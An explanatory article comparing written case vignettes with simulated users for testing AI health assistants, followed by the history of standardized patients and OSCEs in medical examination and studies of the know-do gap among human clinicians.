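# Static case descriptions and simulated users in the evaluation of interactive assistants

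## What is the difference between a written case and a simulated user?

An interactive assistant is an AI system that converses with its user, such as a chatbot that answers health questions or handles refunds for an airline. Evaluators mostly test these systems in one of two ways. The first is to write out a case in full, called a static case description or, in medicine, a vignette, then send it to the assistant and mark the reply. This is usually a single-turn test, with one message and one reply. The second is to have the assistant talk to a simulated user, a program (today usually a language model) that plays the person with the problem and reveals the facts bit by bit. This makes the test multi-turn, with several exchanges. Most of the evidence on how the two methods compare comes from medicine, partly because medical examiners already used trained actors, known as standardized patients,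 alongside written exams.

### One headache, two tests

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant can recognise a dangerous headache. An invented vignette might run as follows.

> A 44-year-old woman has had a severe headache for two hours. It began suddenly while she was carrying shopping upstairs and reached full strength in under a minute. She has vomited once and her neck is stiff. She has had migraines since her twenties. She has no fever, no weakness and no trouble speaking, and she has taken nothing for the pain. What should she do? (A) Rest at home. (B) See a doctor in the next few weeks. (C) See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. (D) Go to an emergency department now.

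The answer is D, and it depends largely on the second sentence. A headache that peaks in under a minute is a thunderclap headache. Its most common cause is subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, according to *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a Portuguese checklist of headache warning signs. Exertion at onset, vomiting and neck pain make a bleed more likely. The absence of weakness does little to rule one out, since *Approach to the Diagnosis and Management of Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports that up to half of patients with a bleed have a normal neurological examination. Most people with a thunderclap headache and no neurological signs have something else (6.2% had a bleed in one cohort), so the evaluator marks the recommended course of action (the disposition) and does not require a diagnosis.

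With a simulated user, a program plays the same woman. It has the same facts in a hidden case record, and a disclosure rule determines which ones it volunteers and which it gives only when asked. She opens with "I've got a terrible headache and I feel sick. I do get migraines. What's best to take?" The assistant asks how long she has had it and whether she has taken anything, and she replies that it has been two hours and she has taken nothing yet. Everything so far fits a migraine. If the assistant then asks whether the pain built up or came on all at once, she gives the missing fact: "All at once. I was on the stairs with the shopping and it just hit me." The assistant passes if it now sends her to an emergency department, and fails if it never asks and suggests a painkiller and a dark room, although it might well have chosen D on the vignette.

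| | Written case | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the facts | The author, beforehand | The assistant, through its questions, within the disclosure rule |
| Order and wording | The author fixes both, often in clinical terms | Both depend on the questions; the language is everyday speech |
| Questions from the assistant | None, or none that anyone answers | Allowed, usually up to a limit on turns |
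| When the score falls | After the first reply | After the final advice, or over the whole conversation |
| How the evaluator scores | Usually against an answer key | Against a key, or with a grader who reads free text |

The first row matters most, because whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the clinical work by deciding what is relevant and stating it clearly. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about vignettes that other researchers wrote to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot. Those vignettes are in the first person, but they contain exact symptom durations, counts of inhaler doses and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values. The writer of a vignette also settles doubts that a real conversation would leave open. For example, a woman who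 says that her headache "came on over a few minutes" may still be describing a thunderclap headache. According to *Other primary headaches*, a one-minute cut-off captures up to 75% of thunderclap headaches and a five-minute cut-off captures 95%.

The ban on questions also has a drawback. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer patient-style messages in prose, 60% of the replies made the advice to escalate conditional on something the model had not been told, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. A single-turn test has to treat such a reply as the final answer, even though it may be only the start of a conversation.

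Scoring also differs. A forced-choice answer, a reply restricted to one of a few options, can be scored with just an answer key. Free text has to be read, and in large evaluations this is usually done by a judge model, a language model that grades an answer or a whole conversation. Judge models make mistakes and disagree with each other. The two that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used differed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to patient-style messages. Judge models may also favour text from their own model, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this self-preference in both single answers and patient conversations. Some conversational tests add scoring rules for particular errors. The first case in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which is similar to the invented case, involves a woman in her 40s with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. An assistant that discharges her scores zero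 for that phase of the case.

The line between the two methods is less sharp than the table suggests, because it depends on the disclosure rule. If the woman on the stairs mentioned the sudden onset in her first message, the conversation would test little more than a written case does. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 simulated consultations built from published hospital cases, instructs its simulated patient to answer only what the assistant asks to avoid this. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues argue that a talkative patient would favour models that ask few questions over models that ask good ones.

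### More than one thing changes at a time

A gap between a vignette score and a conversation score often comes from several changes together, rather than from conversation alone. The number of turns, the completeness of the facts, the wording and the answer format can each vary independently.

Wording and answer format are the easiest differences to separate, since neither requires a second turn. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took 60 vignettes and had each rewritten as a patient's message without changing the facts. One original lists the blood results of a 23-year-old man with diabetes, with units and reference ranges; in the rewrite, he says that the results have just appeared on his patient portal and that several are flagged. With the original wording, the models chose an acceptable disposition in 81.8% of responses when they had to give a letter and 80.6% when they wrote freely. With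 the patient's wording, the figures were 84.4% and 78.7%. Patient wording was thus associated with a slightly higher score when models gave a letter and a slightly lower one when they wrote freely, so no single number describes its effect. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the original letter format asked for an explanation and the new one forbade it.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the pace of disclosure. They split complete instructions for programming, arithmetic and writing tasks into small pieces, then compared three versions: the original text, all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, and the pieces given one per turn by a simulated user. The rewording did little harm, since the 15 models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when given the list. When the same pieces were spread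 over several turns, performance fell by 39%. Unlike the woman with the headache, this simulated user keeps supplying pieces until the assistant succeeds or none remain, so missing facts cannot explain the final failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may lose less, but the three-way design is useful either way.

Comparing results from vignettes and conversations can be badly misleading if the answer format also differs. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran the same cases as vignettes and as conversations, each with and without four answer options. GPT-4, a model long since superseded, diagnosed 82.0% of the vignettes correctly with options and 26.4% of the conversations without them. An evaluator who had only those two numbers would attribute the whole drop of almost 56 points to the conversation.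 With the answer format held constant, switching from vignettes to conversations lowered accuracy by 19 points with options and 22 without. Removing the options lowered it more, by 33 points on vignettes and 36 in conversations.

### Three steps to a good outcome

For the woman with the headache to end up in an emergency department, three things ordinarily have to happen. The needed facts must reach the assistant, the assistant must then advise correctly, and she must understand the advice and follow it. As a formula:

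P(success) ≈ P(facts arrive) × P(correct advice, given the facts) × P(user understands and follows, given correct advice)

In an invented example, users mention the sudden onset in 70% of conversations. When they do, the assistant recommends emergency care 80% of the time, and 60% of the users who receive that recommendation act on it. About one user in three (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336) therefore seeks emergency care on the assistant's advice. An evaluator who tested the assistant only on the vignette would report 80%.

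The product is only approximate, partly because people can reach the right outcome by other routes. When a cautious assistant doesn't learn about the onset, it might still send 30% of users with a bad headache to hospital. If 60% of them comply, that adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. Some users will also go to hospital despite being given the wrong advice. If a tenth of the 35% who get wrong advice do so, the total rises by another 0.035, to 0.425.

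A subtler error arises when the two factors come from separate tests. Suppose that in half the cases the facts arrive 90% of the time and the assistant is right 90% of the time when it has them, while in the other half both figures are 50%. Each factor averages 70%, and multiplying the averages gives 49%. The true rate of correct advice on full facts is the mean of 81% and 25%, which is 53%. Multiplying the averages ignores the tendency of hard cases to be hard at more than one step. Laban and colleagues' result also suggests that an assistant may use facts less well when they arrive piecemeal, so a vignette may overstate the second factor.

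Even so, the decomposition helps explain the results of a large experiment with real people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose a disposition, most of them with the help of one of three language models. Given the full scenario text, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, and participants then named one in fewer than 34.5%. Dividing each rate by the one before it gives about 0.72 for the first step and roughly a half for the last. Both figures are rough, because the first also includes any harm that conversation did to the models' reasoning, and because participants could name conditions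 the model had never raised. The transcripts do support the idea that facts went missing. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, although the participant had the whole scenario, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those 16.

### What each test can measure

| | Facts reach the assistant | Assistant advises correctly | User understands and follows |
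|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | No, the author supplies them | Yes, on complete facts | No |
| Simulated user | Yes, under that program's disclosure rule | Yes, on whatever facts came out | Only for the program's own final choice |
| Real-user test | Yes, if the evaluator knows the full case and reads the transcripts | Yes, from the transcripts | Yes |

The final score of a simulated conversation mixes the first two factors, and separating them takes extra work. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) uses an Information Coverage Rate, which is the number of relevant facts the assistant has drawn out divided by the number in the case record. Coverage and correct diagnosis generally rose together across models, but the GPT-5 models did well on relatively few facts, while the Qwen2.5 models collected many and diagnosed less well. The measure is limited because it weighs all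 relevant facts equally. An assistant that draws out seven of eight facts about the headache has a coverage of 87.5%, but it may still give dangerous advice if the missing fact is the sudden onset.

Ravenda and colleagues separate the effect of questioning from the effect of reasoning by swapping transcripts. They took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that had done best in their interactive test, removed its diagnoses and asked the other models to diagnose from the transcripts. Llama 4 Scout had reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 23.6% of its own conversations. It reached 48.0% with GLM's transcripts and 57.9% with the complete case. Most of the gap between its own conversations and the complete case therefore came from questions it had failed to ask. However, the transcripts include GLM's written interpretations of medical images, so they pass on some of its reasoning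 as well as the facts.

Measuring the third factor requires real people. A simulated user can choose a disposition at the end of a conversation, but the result shows how one language model interprets another's advice. A test that gives real people written scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, measures how well they understand the advice and what they choose to do, though they are not in pain or frightened.

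The right test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), issued by the American Psychological Association and two other bodies, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, not of the test alone. A vignette score may be valid evidence that an assistant gives sound advice when it has complete facts, but poor evidence that people who consult it will get the right care. The *Standards* distinguish two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a vignette does when it doesn't require the assistant to ask questions, or the scores can reflect something irrelevant, such as a simulated user misunderstanding a clear question.

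A score is reliable if it stays consistent when the evaluator repeats the measurement with a new run, another judge or an equivalent case. Scores can vary because the assistant itself is inconsistent. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Conversations make this problem worse because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. Laban and colleagues measured the gap between an assistant's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over repeated runs of the same task. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, a gap of around 30 points remained even when the simulated user's randomness was also set to zero. An evaluator who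 compares two assistants through conversations therefore needs many more runs per case than one who uses vignettes.

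## Why did medicine add trained actors to written examinations?

In the 1960s medical schools examined students mainly through written papers and bedside examinations, and both had serious faults. Multiple-choice papers were replacing essays, which covered little ground and were graded inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge well, but as Thiessen, Fischer and Huwendiek (2019) point out in *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, they cannot test communication or practical skill. Bedside examinations involved patients, but each student saw only a few, so the mark depended heavily on which patients and examiners the student got. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, recounts that the US National Board of Medical Examiners abandoned its clinical oral examination after finding that its examiners' marks barely agreed.

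### The programmed patient and the circuit of stations

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the first trained patient in 1963. According to UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, three experiences led him to the idea. As a chief resident, he worked under a doctor who watched each student's whole examination of a patient because nobody else was observing the students. Later, a patient he had recruited for a specialist examination admitted to punishing a hostile candidate by switching his Babinski sign, a toe reflex that points to nerve damage, from one foot to the other. Then, while filming a neurological examination with an artist's model, Barrows realised that he could teach someone to simulate such signs.

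Rose McWilliams played "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. Barrows based the role on a real patient and coached McWilliams to reproduce that patient's anxiety, reflexes, loss of sensation and blindness in one eye. After each student, McWilliams filled in a checklist of what the student had done. Barrows called her a programmed patient. His definition, which the Association of Standardized Patient Educators still cites, required a performance so accurate that a skilled clinician could not detect it. Many colleagues were appalled. One reaction was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and people who invited Barrows to lecture on neurology often asked him to leave the actors out.

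A programmed patient gave every student the same case and put an observer in the room, but tested students on only one case. Ronald Harden, a Scottish clinical teacher, addressed this limitation. In his foreword to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Zabar, Kachur and colleagues, 2013), he recalls that the British final clinical examination sampled too little and was unreliable, while a correct multiple-choice answer did not show that a student had the skills of a good doctor. In the structured examination that he and his colleagues described in 1975, students moved around a hospital ward through a series of five-minute stations. Sixteen stations took 85 minutes. A student might take a history at one station and answer questions about it at the next, without being able to go back and fill gaps. Examiners watched students at some of the stations and marked them against a checklist.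 A doctor whom the students didn't know could play the patient, working from a short brief about a nurse with asthma.

Accounts differ on who invented the OSCE (objective structured clinical examination). *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), a guide for medical teachers, follows the usual account and credits Harden's 1975 report. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, objects that this report described only a "structured examination". Gleeson joined Harden in Dundee in 1975. He writes that he chose the full name for a diploma dissertation in 1977, coined the acronym a few weeks later because the name was awkward to repeat in a questionnaire, and helped to run the first OSCE in the Dundee surgery finals that June. He and Harden published the name in 1979. Gleeson also traces part of the method to the "steeplechase",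 a histology test he took in Dublin in 1965, in which students moved along a row of microscopes.

Gleeson has an obvious interest in the matter, but he reproduces the dissertation's title page and cites dated memos. He also calls the 1975 report a key development, so the two accounts are easy to reconcile. Harden's team had published the circuit of stations by 1975, and the name and the first full-scale examination under it came two years later.

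### One station, step by step

The woman with the sudden headache would be a typical patient for a history-taking station. In this invented example, the candidate reads a card on the door: "This 44-year-old woman has a headache. Take a history and advise her. You have ten minutes." Real cards can be just as brief. In a sample case from the College of Family Physicians of Canada, the candidate learns only that Aurora Enderby-Smith is 32 and new to the practice. In the case description, which the candidate does not see, Enderby-Smith has a hormonal disorder, recurrent sinusitis and questions about fertility.

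The actor has a case record and a disclosure rule, which might look like this.

| What the actor knows | When she says it |
|---|---|
| She has a terrible headache, feels sick and gets migraines | In her opening line |
| It has lasted two hours and she has taken nothing | When the candidate asks |
| It came on all at once, on the stairs | Only if the candidate asks how it began |
| Her neck is stiff | Only if the candidate asks about her neck or other symptoms |
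| She has no fever, weakness or trouble speaking | A plain "no" to each question |
| She has to collect her son from school | When the candidate tells her to go to hospital |

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* used the same kind of rule to test Dutch out-of-hours telephone lines. The callers had scripted answers to a set of obligatory questions and gave each one only if the call handler asked for it. A panel of general practitioners had checked beforehand that the scenarios were realistic and that no further questions were needed to judge urgency.

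Actors need practice to avoid revealing too much too soon. Zabar and colleagues warn that novice actors tend to give away everything they know at the start, perhaps because they are relieved to have remembered it. Casting matters too, because an actor who has had migraines may describe them convincingly but may also add details from her own history.

Zabar and colleagues recommend that all the actors playing a role read the case aloud together, watch a recorded example and practise with one another. Each actor also takes a turn as the candidate, to appreciate how hard the case is. The trainers ask them to make the mistakes a real candidate might, which eases their nerves about performing well. The training ends with a trial run of the whole examination. Zabar and colleagues usually spend four to six hours on this training, including at least two on the checklist, and cite 10 to 20 hours for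 examinations with more at stake. *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation* reports that the University of Pittsburgh gives its actors 16 hours of basic training before they learn any particular case.

Trainers then have to check that the performance stays the same. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* distinguish consistency within one actor's performances from consistency between actors who share a role. A Dutch study of how doctors talk about uncertainty, *Clinicians’ tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, avoided differences between actors by using the same experienced man for every consultation. A large examination can't rely on one actor, because many candidates have to see the same "patient" at once.

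The time limit is part of the test. Conventional stations last five to ten minutes, so a candidate who spends eight minutes on the patient's history of migraines has little time left to ask about today's headache or explain the danger. The actor also has to keep answers and displays of distress brief, because they use up the candidate's time.

After the encounter, an examiner or the actor completes a checklist. One item might be "asks how quickly the headache reached its worst". Zabar and colleagues suggest three levels (not done, partly done, well done), since many raters dislike choosing between yes and no. A global rating records an overall judgement, such as whether the actor would recommend the doctor to a friend. Newble prefers to combine the two, using checklists for specific content and global ratings for matters such as the candidate's general approach.

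Examiners can also use a global judgement to set the pass mark. In the borderline group method, which Newble describes, they class each candidate as a pass, a fail or borderline, separately from the checklist. The average checklist score of the borderline candidates becomes the pass mark for that station. For example, if three borderline candidates scored 11, 12 and 13, the pass mark would be 12.

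### Why one case is not enough

Newble reports that disagreement between examiners was a trivial source of error in the OSCE compared with case specificity. Case specificity means that a candidate's mark on one problem is little help in predicting the mark on another, even when the two problems are similar. For example, a student who recognises a dangerous headache may well miss a heart attack at the next station. The OSCE's designers had expected inconsistent examiners to be the main source of error, and checklists did make examiners agree more.

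Examiners therefore need to know how many stations are enough. They express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Thiessen and colleagues give 0.80 as a common minimum for high-stakes tests. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R of a test with k stations from the reliability r of a single station:

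R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning* (Vaughan, Orrock and Grace, 2017) reports on an examination of 15 Australian osteopathy students at five ten-minute stations, without actors. At each station, an examiner presented a case in three instalments and asked questions about it. The reliability of the five-station examination was 0.53. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.53 / (5 − 4 × 0.53), or about 0.184, for a single station.

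| Stations | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Observed | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10 × 0.184 / (1 + 9 × 0.184) | 0.69 |
| 20 | 20 × 0.184 / (1 + 19 × 0.184) | 0.82 |

The formula reaches 0.80 at 18 stations, the number Vaughan and colleagues also report. It assumes that the added stations resemble the original five. Adding stations also has diminishing returns. Going from five stations to ten adds 0.16, while the next ten add only 0.13.

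Asking more questions at each station hardly improves reliability, because much of the variation in marks is tied to the stations. Vaughan and colleagues used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in marks among its sources. In their data, general differences between students made up 9.5% of the variation in individual marks, differences between stations made up 18.4%, and particular students doing better or worse at particular stations made up another 21.0%. Most of the rest arose question by question, and it largely averages out because each student received 55 scored marks. The station-related variation averages out over only five stations. On these figures, doubling the questions at each station would raise reliability from 0.53 to 0.54, whereas doubling the stations would raise it to 0.69.

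The reliability also depends on the purpose of the test. The figure of 0.53 counts differences in station difficulty and examiner strictness as error, which is right when a student has to reach a fixed standard. If the aim were only to rank these 15 students, who all met the same five examiners, those differences would cancel out and the reliability would be about 0.67. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few students. Each examiner also stayed with one case, so nobody can tell from the data whether low marks at a station came from a difficult case or a strict examiner.

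Actual OSCEs also have to be long to be reliable. Newble's own 90-minute examination had a reliability of about 0.6. By the formula, it would need to be 2.7 times as long, or four hours, to reach 0.80, and Newble gives four to eight hours as the length an OSCE needs when used alone. His school instead added a 90-minute written paper with a reliability of 0.8, and the combined reliability was also 0.8. This is a large part of why medicine kept written examinations when it added actors, since a written paper covers far more problems in an hour. Adding the paper does not, however, make the 90 minutes with patients a more reliable measure of how a student talks to them.

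### Actors in ordinary clinics

A candidate in an OSCE knows that the patient is acting. Researchers send actors into clinics as unannounced standardized patients to see what doctors do on a normal working day. *Using Standardized Patients to Measure Quality* (Glassman, Luck and colleagues, 2000) reports sending 22 actors with eight different cases to 20 doctors, who detected the actors in 3% of the visits. The actors can't take notes in front of the doctor, so the results depend on what they remember afterwards.

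Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, tested actors' memories of their visits against hidden recordings at four primary care clinics in California. Of 163 eligible doctors, 144 agreed to see actors at some point over two academic years. The researchers trained 45 professional actors in eight cases, two each for lung disease, diabetes, vascular disease and depression. After each visit, the actor marked 35 to 45 checklist items as done or not done. Forty visits, one per actor, produced a usable recording from a device disguised as a pen. A trained abstractor scored the transcripts against the same checklist without relying on the actors' answers.

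The actors and the transcripts agreed on 91% of 1,258 items, with a kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.81. The actors recorded 95% of the items that the transcripts showed a doctor had done, and correctly left unmarked 85% of those the doctor had not done. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the actor gave undeserved credit. Luck and Peabody had told the actors to give doctors the benefit of the doubt, which probably explains much of this. Some speech on the recordings was also unclear because two people were talking at once. The effect on a doctor's total was small. On the fitted line, a doctor who had done 60% of the items according to the recording would score about 62% from the actor.

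These results cover only what a microphone can pick up. Luck and Peabody left out 287 items from the physical examination because the recordings could not confirm them. They also recorded each actor only once, so they could not measure whether actors performed consistently across visits. Doctors reported detecting the actor in 27 of the 40 recorded visits, although Luck and Peabody later write only that "some" were detected. Detection makes it harder to treat the visits as ordinary practice, since a doctor who suspects a test may be more careful, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between checklist and recording.

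Some later researchers have used recordings instead of relying on memory. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, a study of Chinese clinics, the actors wore hidden recorders, and investigators completed the questionnaire from the recordings after each visit.

### What actors cost, and what checklists miss

Actors' wages are only part of the expense. *Standardized Patient Practices*, a survey of 61 North American programmes, found that actors trained for an average of 5.5 hours and earned an average of $15 an hour for training and $16 for performing. At those rates, sending 100 candidates through ten 15-minute stations would take 250 hours of acting and cost $4,000, plus $825 to train ten actors. The school would also have to find rooms, write and test the cases, and pay examiners. Preparation was among the first objections Gleeson heard from visiting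 academics in the 1970s.

Checklists also have a drawback, which Newble calls trivialization. Their writers tend to list what is easy to define, and unless they weight the items, every question earns the same credit. Suppose the headache station has 15 one-mark items. A candidate who asks about sleep, alcohol, diet and nine other things but never about the onset scores 12. Another asks six good questions, hears about the stairs and sends the woman to hospital, and scores 7. Students who know the list will also learn to recite it. The College of Family Physicians of Canada tells its examiners not to mark the patient's experience of illness as a checklist. Merely asking about feelings, ideas, functioning and expectations is not enough to pass.

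Global ratings are one remedy, and Newble reports that trained assessors can use them at least as reliably as checklists. A good first impression can still sway raters. Some examiners disliked having their judgement reduced to ticks, and one told Gleeson that the work was "intellectual boredom".

It is less certain how much the actors vary. Newble concludes that well-trained actors are stable over time, and Glassman and colleagues found no variation between actors in seven of their eight cases. But an actor who volunteers a detail a little too readily makes the station easier for every candidate she meets, and a checklist of the candidate's behaviour will not show this.

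### The rise and end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

The largest American use of trained actors in medical examinations began with graduates of foreign medical schools. The commission that certifies them for US training wanted evidence of their clinical competence and their English, and in 1998 it made an examination with actors compulsory. In 2004 the National Board extended the requirement to US graduates through Step 2 Clinical Skills, part of the national licensing examination. Candidates travelled to one of five centres for 12 scored encounters of 15 minutes each and wrote a note after every one. The actors rated the encounters, and doctors rated the notes. According to Zabar and colleagues, candidates had to pass clinical work, communication and spoken English separately.

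Supporters saw examinations with trained actors as a check that written papers could not provide. In his preface to Zabar and colleagues' book, Mack Lipkin argues that clinical knowledge does not translate directly into clinical skill, so somebody has to watch doctors with patients. A national examination also gave medical schools a reason to teach those skills and spared them from being the only judges of their own students.

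Critics, many of them medical students, objected mainly to the price. By its last years the examination cost more than $1,000, before travel, and over nine in ten US graduates passed at the first attempt. Critics thought this was too much to spend on identifying a few weak candidates, whom schools could find with their own OSCEs. Supporters could reply that students passed because they had prepared for it. The pass rate alone can't show who was right, because it doesn't measure how many students would have lacked the skills without the examination.

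The pandemic halted the examination in 2020. Its sponsors worked on relaunching it but ended it permanently in January 2021, a decision Gleeson calls regrettable. Medical schools again became largely responsible for testing these skills in US graduates. Britain has since introduced a national licensing assessment. Medical schools there run the clinical part themselves, and the regulator's guidance lists the OSCE among the formats they can use.

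## Do written cases and trained actors give the same verdict on human clinicians?

In American clinics, groups of doctors have averaged nearly the same score on vignettes as with unannounced actors. In India and China, clinicians have often recommended sound care in a vignette and then done far less for an actor with the same symptoms. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in whom the studies tested, what they counted and how they ran the vignettes.

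### Close averages in American clinics

John Peabody, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, led the best-known American comparisons. The first, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), describes a 1997 study at two outpatient clinics for military veterans. Nearly all the eligible doctors agreed to take part, and the researchers picked ten at random from each clinic. Each doctor saw eight unannounced actors and completed eight vignettes that matched the actors' cases. The researchers also read the medical record of every visit. They scored all three sources by the percentage of criteria the doctor met, using the same criteria from national guidelines and local expert panels.

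The doctors averaged 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% in the records. The order was the same for all four conditions, for simple and complex cases, and for junior and senior doctors. It was less clear within parts of a visit, such as history-taking and treatment.

Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, repeated the comparison at two veterans' centres and two large private ones. They drew on the same 144 volunteers as Luck and Peabody's study of hidden recordings and randomly chose 116 of them to see actors, complete vignettes or do both, so not every doctor has both scores. The average scores were 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% in the records.

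Results were similar for preventive care. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation in the quality of preventive care* (2004) covers 71 doctors, 480 actor visits and 480 matching vignettes, scored on 11 items such as vaccination and cancer screening. Doctors completed 57% of the items according to the actors, 54% on the vignettes and 46% according to the records. Scores ranged from 40% to 67% between clinics, and the vignettes detected this variation about as well as the actors did.

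In all three studies, doctors did slightly better with actors than on vignettes. Actors in Luck and Peabody's study sometimes gave undeserved credit, which may explain a little of the difference. Doctors may also do things out of habit during a visit that they forget to mention in a vignette.

Comparison with medical records is a weak test. In UCSF's press release *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), Peabody cites another of his studies, in which records listed secondary diagnoses correctly in only 27% of cases. A low score from the records may therefore reflect poor note-taking as much as poor care.

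### The know-do gap in India and China

The know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians say they would do for a patient and what they actually do. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, studies in India and Tanzania first drew attention to it.

A study in Delhi found one of the largest gaps between written cases and actors. Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, sent actors to 100 private providers, of whom 29 had a standard medical degree. The rest practised alternative medicine or had little or no formal training. In one case, the actor described two to three weeks of cough and fever, which should make a clinician suspect tuberculosis. Some weeks later, interviewers presented the same case to the providers as a vignette, and 69 completed it. Of these, 73% ordered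 a chest X-ray or sputum test in the vignette, but only 10% had done so for the actor. Providers detected just 5% of the actors, so few can have changed their behaviour because they knew they were being tested.

In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues tested 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, four-fifths of whom had no medical qualification. Each practitioner completed two vignettes, one about a child with diarrhoea and one about a child with pneumonia. An actor also visited each practitioner, playing the father of a child with one of these illnesses who was supposedly at home. The visits for diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes on average. Oral rehydration salts were the right treatment for diarrhoea. In the vignette, 72.4% of practitioners offered them, often with unnecessary drugs, but only 17.4% offered them to the actor.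 The share who gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts was 20.9% in the vignette and 71.9% with the actor.

For pneumonia, which requires antibiotics, Mohanan and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the share of practitioners who gave other drugs instead. That share was 11.8% in the vignette and 14.8% with the actor. Another 4.7% gave no treatment in the vignette, and another 21.0% gave none to the actor. The rest gave antibiotics, 83.5% in the vignette and 64.2% with the actor, a gap of 19 points. Some of those who gave no treatment may have sensibly referred the child, who was ill enough to need a hospital, but the researchers had no data on referrals.

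Three studies from rural China used a similar design. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* covers village and township doctors. *The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 504 actor visits for diarrhoea, tuberculosis or angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave vignettes about diabetes and angina to 306 providers in Sichuan and sent actors to their clinics a month later.

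| Study | Measure | Vignette | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* | Correct management | 81% | 36% |
| Gao and colleagues | Recommended questions and examinations completed | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| | Correct diagnosis | 61.1% | 42.5% |
| | Correct treatment | 64.1% | 39.7% |
| Meng and colleagues, township health centres | Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | 48.2% | 2.1% |
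| | Diagnosis of angina | 23.8% | 25.5% |

The scoring exaggerated the fall in diabetes diagnoses because it required providers to specify type 2. In about 80% of the visits the provider told the actor that it was diabetes, but only about 4% specified the type. For angina, providers were about as likely to make the diagnosis with the actor as in the vignette, but their treatment was significantly worse with the actor.

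### Why the results differ

Scoring explains part of the contrast between the American and Asian results. Peabody's team averaged many criteria, while the Indian studies also reported single decisive actions, such as ordering a chest X-ray. As with an unweighted OSCE checklist, omitting one vital test barely lowers such an average. Scores of this kind can hide a large difference in treatment. In Gao and colleagues' study, clinicians' completion of recommended questions and examinations was less than three points lower with actors than in vignettes, but their rate of correct treatment was 24 points lower. Peabody's criteria did include diagnosis and treatment, so counting questions can't fully explain the agreement between vignettes and actors in the American results. But a five-point difference in an average could still conceal a larger one in the decisions that matter most.

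Similar group averages also don't show that the two methods agree about individual doctors. Suppose one doctor scores 90% on vignettes and 50% with actors, while a colleague scores 50% on vignettes and 90% with actors. The pair averages 70% on both methods, but each method ranks a different doctor first. The 2000 study recommended vignettes for measuring the care provided by a group of physicians. By 2004, Peabody was telling UCSF's press office that vignettes were a very precise way to measure an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses, which close group averages can't establish.

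Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, watched 20 practitioners in Myanmar examine a real child with a fever and then a doll whose "mother" was an actor. The average totals were almost identical, at 46.8 and 45.5 out of 61, and agreement on the total score was moderate. The history-taking averages were also close, at 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, but practitioners' individual scores agreed no better than chance. Nearly everyone scored high on history-taking, so the scores differed too little between practitioners to show much agreement.

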